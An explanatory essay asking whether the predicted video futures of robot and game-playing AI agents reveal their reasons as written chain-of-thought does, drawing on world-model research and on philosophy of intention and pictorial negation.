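# Whether an AI agent's rendered futures reveal its reasons as written reasoning does

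## What a rendered future and a written chain of reasoning are

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations, such as camera images, and puts out actions, such as commands to a robot arm or moves in a game. Many agents now also produce something a person can inspect. Some predict what will happen next, and engineers can display the prediction as images or video. Others write out steps of reasoning in words before they act. People use both kinds of record to try to learn why the agent acted as it did. But different mechanisms produce the two records, and their value as evidence depends on details of those mechanisms that the video or text doesn't show.

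### From camera image to predicted image

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a system for a scene with a camera, a table, a cup and a robot arm with a two-finger gripper. Its core is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given the agent's actions. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count models as world models whether they predict pixels, learned features, objects, physical variables or only rewards, and they treat turning the prediction back into an image as optional.

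Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that predicting every pixel is possible but often wasteful, because images are full of lighting, texture and background that are irrelevant to the task. V-JEPA 2-AC instead works on latent states, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent a situation. Its encoder network converts each camera frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all, and none of them has a label such as "cup" or "handle".

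The robot's action is a much shorter list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Given the latent state, the arm's pose and an action, the world model predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later. When that prediction is fed back in with another action, the model predicts the state after that. A sequence of predictions built this way is called a rollout. Researchers often call it an imagined future, meaning only that the model computed it without the robot moving.

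People can't read 360,000 unlabelled numbers, so the V-JEPA 2 team built a decoder, a network that turns latent states into images. They trained it separately on real frames, penalising the difference between its image and the actual frame, and then applied it to predicted states. A rendered future is a rollout shown to people as images or video. In one demonstration, the team ran the world model twice on the same arm movements, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the resulting images, the cup moves with the arm when the gripper is closed and stays where it was when the gripper is open, which shows that the model has learned the difference between holding a cup and not holding it.

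In another, less accurate rendering, the cup was slightly lower than in the real recording and the background was blurred. The team attributed the cup's position to errors building up in the world model, and the blur partly to the simple decoder. Both networks therefore shape the picture, but only the world model affects the robot's behaviour, because V-JEPA 2-AC plans without the decoder. The same is true of *Qantara* (2026), a similar system whose decoder draws the paper's figures and never runs when the agent acts.

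Some decoders affect what the world model learns. In DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust the rest of the world model. The latent states therefore have to hold enough information to reconstruct what the agent observed.

### Reward and value

To decide what to do, an agent needs a way to rank outcomes as well as forecast them. This is usually a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes and so determines what the agent is trained or designed to pursue. For the cup, the rule might give 1 if the cup stands on the shelf at the end and 0 otherwise. Because a reward like this comes only at the end, many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a state.

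*Cosmos Policy* (2026), on a robot system from NVIDIA and Stanford, defines the value of a state for tasks scored only at the end. The value at step t is the average of γ^(H−t) × R over possible futures, where R is the final score, H is the last step, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little under 1, that makes distant success count for less. With γ at 0.99, certain success 20 steps away has a value of about 0.82 and an even chance of the same success about 0.41, but a rendered frame shows neither number.

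Some agents have no reward function that an engineer could look up. V-JEPA 2-AC receives an image of the goal, such as the cup in its new place, and scores a rollout by the distance between the rollout's last latent state and the latent state of that image. Many robot systems instead learn to copy human demonstrations.

What a rendered future can reveal about an action depends on how the two are connected. They can be connected in four main ways, and some systems can switch between them.

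### Futures used only in training

The Dreamer agents use a world model for training. DreamerV3 generates rollouts of 16 steps, a network called the critic estimates the value of the states in them, and the policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions) learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. In the real game, the policy picks each action directly from the current latent state, in Hafner and colleagues' words "without lookahead planning". The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this use of a world model background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which planned when choosing each action.

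*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned in this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent trained on recordings and imagined play, without access to the game itself. The paper's pictures of imagined play are decoded training sequences, so they show what the policy practised on rather than what led to any one move. The designers also blocked the task description from directly influencing the world model's predictions, so the task can affect the predicted frames only through the actions.

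An engineer could run a new rollout of the policy from the agent's current state. This might forecast the agent's behaviour quite well, but the agent would have acted the same way if nobody had run the rollout.

### Futures that a planner compares

V-JEPA 2-AC uses its world model to choose actions before it moves. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, predicts the latent state each would lead to, and keeps the ten whose predicted states are closest to the goal. It then draws new candidates around those ten, and goes through ten such rounds of refinement. The robot carries out the average of the final batch, observes the scene again and repeats the process. The predictions therefore determine the movement, but because the robot executes an average, the model may never have predicted the outcome of that exact action. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a newer family of robot models that also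 search for the actions whose rollout ends nearest to a goal image.

Cosmos Policy proposes several actions, predicts the camera images that would follow each one, estimates the value of each predicted state and executes the action with the highest value. It predicts only still images from the end of the movement, not video of the movement itself. The system can also run without planning. It still generates the images and the value in that mode, but the robot's software can discard them. An observer who had only the images could not tell whether the robot was planning.

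An agent can plan without producing anything that looks like a scene. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which runs 800 simulations per search in board games, all in latent states. MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value and the move to play, and nothing in that training requires the latent state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

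Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that turns the model's internal states into pictures. Playing strength changed little overall. The Go version rated 1,089, against 1,000 without a decoder, and the average score in the Atari game Breakout was 359, against 383. The decoded Go boards were accurate for a few steps ahead but had blurred by step 20. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even for the current screen. An agent with that score presumably tracks the ball somehow, so an object's absence from the picture is only weak evidence that the state doesn't represent it.

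### Futures that come before the action

Other robots generate a video of the task going well, then use inverse dynamics to compute which action would lead from the present scene to a given future scene. An early example is *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), where a small network produced the seven control values for a simulated arm from images. The robot maker 1X uses the method on its humanoid, NEO. Given a text prompt and a starting frame, the world model generates a video of the intended future, an inverse dynamics model extracts the movements, and the robot executes them. 1X also uses the inverse dynamics model to reject videos whose motion is not physically right for the robot.

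Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, call this pattern imagine-then-execute and write it as a formula:

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

Here o is the current observation, l is the language instruction, v is a possible future video and a is a block of actions. The left side is the probability that the robot takes actions a, given the observation and the instruction. On the right, p(v | o, l) is the probability that the model generates video v from the same inputs, and p(a | o, l, v) is the probability of actions a given that video as well. The integral adds up the product of the two over all possible videos.

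Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to videos in which the gripper takes the cup by the handle and 30% to videos in which it takes the rim. Suppose also that the robot turns its wrist nine times in ten after a handle video and one time in ten after a rim video. The overall chance of a wrist turn is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. In practice the robot draws one video and derives its actions from that, without adding up all the possibilities. If it draws a handle video, people who see that rendered future afterwards cannot tell from it that the model gave rim videos a 30% probability.

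The formula also doesn't show that the video affects the robot's actions, because it is a general rule of probability that holds either way. If p(a | o, l, v) is the same for every v, the robot is acting on the camera image and the instruction alone. The last term includes both of these, so the robot can ignore the video unless its designers prevent it. Only experiments can show how much a given robot does so.

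### Futures generated together with the action

A world-action model is a robot policy trained to predict future video together with its actions. The type has spread fast, and Black Forest Labs released an openly downloadable one, *FLUX 3 Action*, in September 2026. Some world-action models generate the video first, as above, but many produce video and actions at once. NVIDIA's DreamZero starts with random noise in place of the future frames and actions, and removes the noise from both together over several steps. After the robot has moved, the system replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the camera. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) show that this joint prediction can be split mathematically into video prediction followed by inverse dynamics, but they train a single network to do both. They also report that the actions closely match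 the generated video. One would expect this match whether the video guided the actions or both came from some shared internal state.

The joint probability of a video and an action does not determine which should be generated first. It equals the probability of the video times that of the action given the video, and also the probability of the action times that of the video given the action. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *OpenWAM*, a framework in which one architecture can generate the two in either order, jointly, or with the two streams cut off from each other. When the action comes first, the video illustrates a choice the system has already made and cannot have contributed to it, though a viewer might find the video just as convincing.

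Some recent models skip the video when they act. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but produces actions without generating any. *iWAM* (2026) describes a model that runs its video network once and passes the intermediate signals to the part that chooses actions, without producing a finished future to render. These designs save time but leave an observer less to inspect. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a video model passes only such internal signals to the policy, it is harder to tell whether the policy is using information about the future or just relying on features that correlate with the task.

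### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece, so its input for the answer includes the reasoning. Chatbots use chains of thought on mathematics and programming problems, and software agents write them between actions.

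Ye and colleagues describe modular robotic systems in which a general-purpose model writes a sequence of text instructions and a separate controller carries them out. In other robots, and in some self-driving cars, a single model writes a few words about the scene and then produces the movement. A car's model might write that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb and that the car should slow down, and then output the car's path.

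A written chain of reasoning is formally close to imagine-then-execute. Replacing the video v with a text c, and the integral with a sum, gives p(a | o, l) = Σ p(c | o, l) p(a | o, l, c). As in imagine-then-execute, the model still has the observation and the instruction as inputs when it picks the action, so it can write one thing and act on another, and researchers have to test whether it does.

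Both records seem to show deliberation, but a rendered future consists of scenes, while a chain of thought consists of statements. A video of the gripper closing on the rim of the cup shows an expected event. The sentence "take the rim, because the handle is out of reach" describes the same event and also gives a reason for it, which may or may not be the real one. Can an observer learn from scenes alone why the robot took the rim? And what would show that the robot acted on a reason given in writing?

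## What it means to know an agent's reason

Someone who sees the robot take the cup by its rim and asks why might want any of several answers. The cup was going to end up on the shelf. The robot was clearing the table. The handle faced the wall. The other grip would have knocked over a glass. All four could be true together, and each answers a different question. It is also possible that none of them had anything to do with how the arm moved, however plausible they look in a picture or a sentence. An observer can therefore put five questions to any record:

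1. What did the agent expect to happen?
2. What was it after?
3. Which features of the situation or the outcome counted?
4. What did it reject, and why?
5. Did the factor that the record shows or states really produce the action?

Expectation and aim are easy to confuse because people usually expect to get what they are after. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes someone playing a difficult video game who tries to steer a missile into a target but doubts that it will hit. A film of what the player thought most likely to happen might show a miss, and a viewer who took the miss for the player's goal would be wrong.

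### One movement, many descriptions

Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a special sense, the one in which an answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause but not a reason. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question itself.

Her main example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down, and in doing so he pumps water, fills the supply of a house, and poisons the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. All of these describe the same movements. "Why?" puts the descriptions in order: he moves his arm to pump, he pumps to fill the supply, and if he wants the people dead, he fills the supply to poison them. But suppose he knows about the poison and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job.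 Then the chain of reasons stops at the water supply. He expects the poisoning and isn't after it. (Some philosophers would still say that he poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes this view of a similar case, while agreeing that he doesn't intend the harm.)

So an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions, and knowing a person's reason includes knowing which ones. Anscombe also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. The same doubt applies to a robot's written reasoning.

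### Having a reason and acting for it

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (Davidson 1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) has a similar example. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

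In Davidson's account, the basic form of a reason has two parts. One is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, towards actions of some kind. The other is a belief that this action, under some description, is of that kind. A robot that plans has rough counterparts to both. Its reward function gives a higher score when the cup is on the shelf, and the robot predicts that this grip will get the cup there.

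Knowing an agent's aim doesn't always mean knowing its whole reason. James may go to church to please his mother because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it is his duty, and his aim is the same in both cases.

Davidson finds a gap in accounts that only show an action to be reasonable: someone may have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose a robot has been instructed to hold cups by the rim, and this cup's handle is also out of reach. Either fact would make it reasonable to grip the rim. If only the instruction affected the choice, a true and sensible sentence about the handle would still be the wrong answer to the fifth question.

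Davidson argues that when an agent acts for a reason, the reason causes the action. Anscombe denies that the relation between intention and action is causal, and philosophers still disagree about this in the case of people. The dispute doesn't have to be settled for a robot, because whether a particular factor made its arm move as it did is plainly a question about causes, which engineers can investigate by experiment.

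### Two bombers and one film

Bratman later invented two cases that separate what an agent expects from what it aims at. Di Nucci quotes them in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a munitions plant. He knows that the children in the school next to the plant will die, and after much worry he has concluded that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Philosophers mostly use the pair to argue about whether the difference matters morally. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman writes that his main interest is in the psychology, which is also what matters here.

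Di Nucci points out that Bratman's two pilots may not face the same options, since Terror Bomber might have no plant to bomb. *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* has a more closely matched version, in which both pilots bomb the same depot beside the same school, but one has picked the target in order to kill the children. Both expect the depot to blow up, the children to die and the enemy to weaken. If each pilot could project a film of the raid he expects, the two films could be identical, even though the children's deaths are a means for one pilot and a side effect for the other.

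Di Nucci raises a good objection to pairs like this. If the pilots want the same thing and have the same beliefs about what would achieve it, nothing seems to explain why their intentions differ, and one of them might as well have tossed a coin. The reading he finds clearest gives them different beliefs. Terror Bomber thinks that the deaths will weaken the enemy and doesn't think that losing the munitions will, and Strategic Bomber thinks the reverse. This makes sense of the difference, but a film of the raid they both expect wouldn't show it. That raid destroys the depot and kills the children, and the pilots disagree about what would happen if it did only one of these.

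Bratman tells the two apart by how they plan, because he thinks of intentions as parts of plans that guide and coordinate what a person does later. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance what time of day to attack and which bombs to use. He will reject a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them. If he learns in mid-air that they have moved to another school, he will try to take his bombs there. None of this holds for Strategic Bomber, who can bomb the plant as planned even if the enemy evacuates the children.

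Suppose that each pilot could also produce a film of what he would do if the children had left. Strategic Bomber's film shows the same raid on the depot, with an empty school beside it. Terror Bomber's film shows the plane turning towards the other school, or going home. In a second pair of films, the children have stayed but the enemy has moved the depot, and this time Strategic Bomber is the one who changes course. Comparing several futures, each starting from a different situation, can thus show what a single future can't.

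Engineers can make such comparisons with an artificial agent by changing the starting scene and running the agent again, but they have to let it choose its action again each time. A world model that is given the original action will predict bombs falling beside an empty school, whichever pilot is flying.

Counterfactual tests also have uses outside philosophy. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, considers how one might help to establish genocidal intent when an army was also defending itself. The tests also have limits. Pruss (2018) imagines a bomber, Alice, whose target contains some military leaders and a CEO. If she would bomb the CEO alone, or would hold off if only the leaders were there, she very likely intends to kill the CEO. But if she would bomb the leaders alone and wouldn't bomb the CEO alone, the CEO's presence might still add to her motivation without being enough by itself.

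Pruss suggests looking for a personal sacrifice that would stop Alice if only the leaders were there but wouldn't stop her if the CEO were there as well. He doubts that Alice could know whether there is one. The test is easier to run on software, because an engineer can increase the penalty for an action step by step, with the feature present and then absent, and see whether the agent switches to something else at a different point.

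### Reasons without a mind

For an artificial agent, then, a reason is a feature of the situation or expected outcome that made the agent choose as it did, so that it would have chosen differently without it. The handle's position was a reason for the rim grip if the robot would have taken the handle had it been within reach and everything else the same. A feature like the CEO's presence, which only shifts the point at which the agent would switch, is a partial reason. Beliefs, desires and awareness are not part of the definition. "Expect" and "after" are also shorthand here. An agent expects what its model predicts, and it is after the outcome that its choices depend on reaching, as Terror Bomber's choices depend on where the children are.

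Someone might object that a robot has no reasons at all, only causes. In Davidson's account, a reason includes an attitude such as wanting, and perhaps nothing in a grid of 360,000 numbers counts as an attitude. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, also warn that people who treat a program as a person, explaining it by what a human would do in its place, may be inaccurate and risk deceiving themselves.

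The same paper describes a way of attributing intentions that can survive the objection. Its method records which actions an agent takes in which situations, described in terms a person has chosen, and needs no access to the agent's program or reward function. The person then proposes a goal, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method calculates the degree to which the agent has that intention at each moment and how reliable the resulting explanation is. "The agent intends to deliver soup" becomes a claim about patterns of behaviour, and these results can show that it is false if the behaviour doesn't fit the goal.

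Philosophers also allow for something between mere movement and human intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places purposeful activity, such as a spider's, above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. Anscombe discusses intention in animals as well as people, and her account of a person's practical reasoning is meant to describe an order among descriptions of the action rather than a series of events in the person's mind. One can still ask what a robot's choice depended on, even if it falls short of the spider in every way that matters morally.

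The definition includes some odd reasons. If the robot's vision network classifies a shadow on the table as an edge, and the robot avoids the handle as a result, the shadow counts as a reason. In a person, we would call this a mistake and look for the belief behind it. But an engineer who wants to know why the robot avoided the handle needs to know about the shadow, so it seems right to include it. Readers who prefer to keep the word "reason" for creatures with minds can read "deciding factor" throughout without changing the five questions.

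### Faithfulness as a causal relation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a record reflects the process that produced the action. It is a stricter standard than plausibility or accuracy about the world. For example, "The handle is out of reach" may be true of the cup, and may be what a sensible person would have written, even if the handle's position did not affect the agent's choice of grip.

Researchers can intervene on a record to test whether it helped to produce an action. They change the record, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes too. In the earlier example of a robot that generates a video before it acts, the robot turned its wrist nine times in ten after a handle video and one time in ten after a rim video. An experimenter could let the robot generate a rim video, then replace it with a handle video while leaving the camera image and the instruction alone.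 In the earlier notation, this compares p(a | o, l, v) with p(a | o, l, v′), where v′ is the replacement. If the chance of a wrist turn rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the video guides the action. If the chance is 0.66 with either video, the video doesn't affect whether the robot turns its wrist.

The action has to follow the content of the new record, not merely change. A robot that receives scrambled frames may drop the cup, but this shows only that bad input can disrupt it. The evidence is much better if the robot receives a clear video of the other grip and then uses that grip.

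To test whether a factor mentioned in an agent's record was a reason for its action, an experimenter has to change the factor itself, not just the record. Suppose a robot picking up a cup writes "take the rim, because the handle is out of reach". The experimenter would need to turn the cup so that the handle is within reach, and let the robot write whatever it writes. Editing the text to say that the handle is within reach, while leaving the cup where it is, would change only the record.

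These experiments can give different results. Suppose editing the text makes the robot reach for the handle, but after the cup is turned, the robot still writes "take the rim" and takes the rim. Then the text affects the grip, but the position of the handle was not the reason for it. Or suppose turning the cup changes the grip and editing the text does not. Then the text stated a real reason, even though the robot could have acted without writing it. A record can be informative without having guided the action, so a negative result from the intervention test shows that the record wasn't needed, but doesn't show that it was false.

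Holding the rest fixed can also be hard. When a model generates video and actions together, there is no finished video to replace before the action begins, so the experimenter has to force the altered frames into the process while it runs. Researchers have now intervened on both kinds of record, and the results differ a good deal between systems.

### A robot that predicted its own mistake

Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) describe a real system to which the five questions can be applied in *GreenWAM*, a world-action model from Sber Robotics Center. They trained a version of it on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations of each task in tidy scenes. The model generates a short block of movements together with a video of what the head camera will see. The robot carries out the movements, observes the scene again and repeats the process.

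To measure how accurate these predictions were, the team decoded the predicted frames at every repetition and compared them with the frames the camera recorded after the robot had moved. They used two scores. LPIPS compares image features extracted by a neural network, and a lower score means the images look more alike. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel and is measured in decibels, where higher is better. Most of a scene stays still while a robot arm moves, so even a model that predicted no change would score fairly well on PSNR. The team therefore compared the predictions with a baseline that repeated the last observed frame. In successful episodes in tidy scenes, the predictions beat the baseline by a median of 9.6 decibels, which corresponds to about one-ninth of the squared error.

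In one failure, the blocks ended up in the wrong order, and the predicted frames showed that same order. The team reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in tidy scenes, and in 19 of them the predicted frames matched what happened, including a block that the robot never released and an object that it dropped beside its target. But in scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, 13 of 20 failures came from the model's perception of the scene. Either its predictions didn't match what happened, or it grasped the wrong object and predicted doing so.

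Sidorov and colleagues conclude that in tidy scenes the policy correctly predicted the results of its actions and chose the wrong actions anyway. The first half of this is well supported, because the frames show what the agent expected. But each prediction covers only the next set of movements, so the finished stack can appear only when the robot is about to complete it. The frames therefore don't show whether the model had already predicted the wrong order when the robot reached for the first block.

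The predicted frames don't reveal what the robot was after. The network may have misread the instruction and aimed for exactly the order it produced, or it may have copied a sequence of movements from a demonstration that began with the blocks in other places, with the order as a by-product. The frames would look the same in both cases. In an example from Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Sidorov and colleagues scored the predicted frames like the detective's list, by how well they matched what happened. A high score makes the frames good forecasts, but a robot can accurately forecast a mistake even if it was trying to do something else.

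Which features counted is also open. The colours of the blocks, their positions and the words of the instruction could each have determined which block the robot picked up first. An experimenter could swap two blocks, or reverse the order in the instruction, and run the policy again from the same start. If the robot always began with the nearest block, that would point to position. As for what it rejected, the frames show one future, and there is no sign in them of whether the model ever gave the correct order any weight. (Explaining why an agent did one thing rather than another needs evidence about both.)

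This analysis doesn't show whether the predicted frames helped produce the movements, because Sidorov and colleagues compared the frames with reality but never altered them. Elsewhere in the paper, they tested whether movements affect the video, using the model before they had trained it for these tasks. They multiplied recorded robot movements by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and had the model predict a video for each. With the movements set to zero, the video kept less than a fifth of its original motion, and in one example some bread stayed on the table instead of ending up on a plate. At 1.5 times the recorded movement, the video had about a quarter more motion. The predicted video therefore depends on the movements that the model receives. Testing whether the movements also depend on the video would require giving the policy frames of the blocks in the correct order and seeing whether the robot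 then stacked them that way.

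## What pictures can and cannot express

Sidorov and colleagues' robot predicted its own mistake accurately, and the frames still gave no clue to what it had been after. Would better frames have helped? Several older arguments about pictures, put together, imply that they would not:

1. Giving a reason for an action means expressing a connection of the kind that "because", "not", "if", "rather than" and "in order to" express.
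2. Pictures have no devices for expressing these connections.
3. So a picture cannot give a reason for an action.

The first premise follows almost directly from what a reason is. A reason is something that made a difference to the choice, so stating one requires an "if" clause about a situation that did not happen. Naming a rejected option requires "rather than", and naming the aim requires "in order to".

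People sometimes give a reason with only a picture, when a question supplies the "because". In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, Grzankowski describes someone who asks how the weather was on a trip and is handed a phone showing a photo of gloom and rain. The same photo would be a good reply to "Why did you come home early?", since the traveller would have picked it to answer that question. A world model produces its frames whether or not anyone has asked it anything, so something other than a question has to supply the "because".

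The argument concerns what a picture expresses, not what a viewer can infer from it. A wet umbrella in a hallway is good evidence of rain, but it expresses nothing. One way to separate the two is to ask where the mistake lies when a viewer forms a false belief. Suppose a rendered future shows the gripper taking the cup by the rim, with the handle turned to the wall, and a viewer concludes that the robot chose the rim because of the wall. If this robot takes every cup by the rim, the viewer is wrong, but the frames are still accurate, since the handle did face the wall and the gripper did take the rim. If the robot had written "take the rim, because the handle is out of reach", the sentence itself would have given a false explanation. It expresses the connection that a viewer of the frames has to guess.

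### The boxer and the man on the slope

The second premise draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. People could use it to show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood in a particular place. Wittgenstein suggests calling such a picture a "proposition-radical", after the chemical radical, a group of atoms that occurs in many different compounds. The boxer picture can likewise be part of several messages without being any one of them.

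Robot systems use pictures in several ways too. V-JEPA 2-AC's goal image may look almost identical to a decoded rollout that reaches the goal, although the first is a target and the second a forecast. Some of Cosmos Policy's images show the predicted results of actions that it then doesn't take. A frame seen on its own could therefore show a goal, a forecast or a rejected option, and an engineer would have to check the software to find out which.

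Wittgenstein's other example is a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. The picture might have looked just the same if he had been sliding downhill in that position, and perhaps a Martian would describe it that way. People don't, but Wittgenstein thinks any compulsion they feel to see him as climbing is psychological rather than logical, so the picture can still be used in other ways.

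According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a stronger conclusion in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that a picture on its own is neither true nor false. There is something to check against the world only when someone adds a description, such as "the man is climbing". Fodor was arguing against the theory that people think in images. Thoughts can be true or false, so if pictures can't be, thoughts are not pictures.

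Another difficulty Fodor raised matters more for expressing reasons. *Fodor on imagistic mental representations* (Burnston, 2020) explains it with the thought that John is tall. An image of John may well show a tall man, but it also shows his build and whether he is standing or lying down, and it doesn't single out his height. Fodor concluded that people have to use an image "under a description". *Logical Relations between Pictures* (Westerhoff, 2005) mentions a similar puzzle from Fodor: is a picture of a cat on a mat true if any cat is on any mat, or only if the cat is as fat as the one in the picture?

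Similarly, a frame of the rim grip also shows that the cup is blue, that there is a glass beside it and that the table is wet. The agent may have chosen the grip because of any of these features, or none of them, and an observer can't tell which from the frame.

Sol Worth, a scholar of visual communication, claimed that pictures cannot express negation in his essay "Pictures Can't Say Ain't", now in the posthumous collection *Studying Visual Communication* (2016). Grzankowski finds it strained to say that a picture of a red cup also shows that the cup isn't green. A viewer can infer this, but the picture doesn't depict it. If painting something red were enough to depict it as not green, the painting would also depict an infinite number of other negative facts, many of which no viewer would ever pick up. Nor can an artist depict that there are no unicorns simply by leaving them out.

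### What video settles

A film removes the ambiguity in Fodor's picture of the old man, because it shows whether he is getting higher or lower and whether his feet are stepping or sliding. A rollout can do the same if the system predicts enough of the movement. V-JEPA 2-AC's short steps would normally be enough, but Cosmos Policy's still images can be ambiguous in the same way as Fodor's picture.

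But the film leaves his purpose open. He may be climbing to get home, or to get away from a dog. If the film showed a dog, the second explanation would be more likely, unless the dog was his. Suppose he would turn back if it rained. A film of him walking on a dry day can't show this, and a film of him turning back in the rain just shows a different walk. Someone could play the two films side by side, but would still have to explain that they show alternatives rather than walks on two different days.

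"Because" is the hardest case, since films do seem to show causes. If the gripper nudges a glass and the glass falls, most viewers will say it fell because the gripper hit it. They infer this from the timing and the contact, and they are usually right. But the "because" in a reason connects something on the table, such as the position of the handle, to the robot's choice of grip. That choice takes place inside a network, where no camera could record it, so even a perfect forecast of everything the camera will see would leave the connection out.

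### Can a picture be true, or say no?

Many philosophers now reject Fodor's claim about truth, as the Encyclopedia's notes acknowledge. Grzankowski's case against a similar view is useful here because he accepts that pictures can't depict negation and still defends them. He is answering the philosophers Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury, whose argument he reconstructs in three steps. First, if people can't use a kind of representation to assert or negate a proposition, it doesn't have propositional content, the kind of content that a declarative sentence has and that can be true or false. Second, people can't assert or negate a proposition with a picture. Therefore, pictures don't have propositional content.

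Grzankowski denies the first step. If a language has no word for fifteen, its speakers can't say that there are fifteen coins on the table, but what they can say is still true or false. Similarly, pictures may express some propositions even if they can't express negative ones.

Grzankowski also uses the point about negation against his opponents. Someone can hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was." Negation applies to propositions, so the painting must have supplied at least one. Crane could answer that "this" only refers to the painting's content, whatever kind of thing that is, and that only the spoken sentence contains a proposition. Grzankowski responds with a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. One person doubts that such a thing could happen, and another says "That's possible." The second speaker means it is possible that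 a man jumps over a moving car, and it is hard to see what "that" contributes to the remark if not this proposition.

This seems right, and it means rendered futures can help answer one of the five questions. A frame with the cup on the shelf can be a correct or incorrect forecast, so an observer can learn from it what the agent expected. But the second premise still holds, because a speaker supplied the "not" in the coronation example and the "possible" in the other.

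Westerhoff defines logical relations between pictures. He imagines a fresco at the end of a room, partly hidden by two columns. Photographs from different spots each miss part of it, but someone could cut out the columns and piece the rest together, so he counts the photographs as jointly implying the whole picture. He then uses implication to define conjunction, disjunction, negation and conditionals, and argues that these correspond to operations people naturally perform when they think about pictures. That is plausible, but the logic then lies in what people do with the pictures. A viewer still has to get the "if" in "the robot would have taken the handle if it could" from outside the rollout's frames.

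*Can pictures say no or not?* (2014), by Oversteegen and Schilperoord, is the most direct answer to Worth. It starts from linguists' distinction between negation and denial. Roughly, negation is part of a statement's description of the world, while denial rejects something that someone has said or assumed. Oversteegen and Schilperoord analysed a set of advertisements, ran a pilot study on them, and concluded that "yes, pictures can say 'no'".

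A pilot study is modest support for so general a claim, but advertisements are a good place to test it. Viewers know that an advertiser chose the picture to get something across, and can ask what that was. Some theories of depiction make this kind of intention central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes one by Catharine Abell, in which what a picture depicts depends partly on its maker's intention to bring something to viewers' minds and to have them recognise that intention. The frames a world model generates for a robot have no intended audience. So even if an advertisement can deny something, it doesn't follow that the same image could do so in a rollout.

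For *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023), Sato and Mineshima collected captions that people had given to photographs and manga illustrations, and looked for phrases of negation. The captions gave some evidence that people take certain images to express negation. People and a neural network then sorted new images by whether they expressed negation. People were right to some extent, while the network did about as well as chance.

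*Visual representation of negation* (2021), an earlier study of comics, used only 18 images of negation in its sorting task, along with corresponding images without negation. People had judged that the 18 depicted negation without help from a sequence of panels or a conventional sign. Seventeen came from the researchers' first experiment, and they added the last by relaxing the threshold for statistical significance to 10%. Clear cases seem hard to find, even in a medium that tells stories through pictures.

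Sato and Mineshima credit people's success to background common sense, which is at least as consistent with viewers inferring a negation as with the image expressing it. One of their examples of a negative sentence is "the train is not coming". A viewer who knows how people behave when trains are late might write that caption for a photograph of people on a platform looking along an empty track. But the photograph would be just as accurate if the train had left a minute earlier and the people were watching it go. A caption containing "not" therefore shows that the viewer arrived at a negative thought, but not whether the image expressed it.

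The network's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. It suggests that this image-processing model hadn't learned the background knowledge people use for the task. Today's models, which learn from text as well as images, might do much better, probably by using the same kind of knowledge.

### Crosses, split screens and overlays

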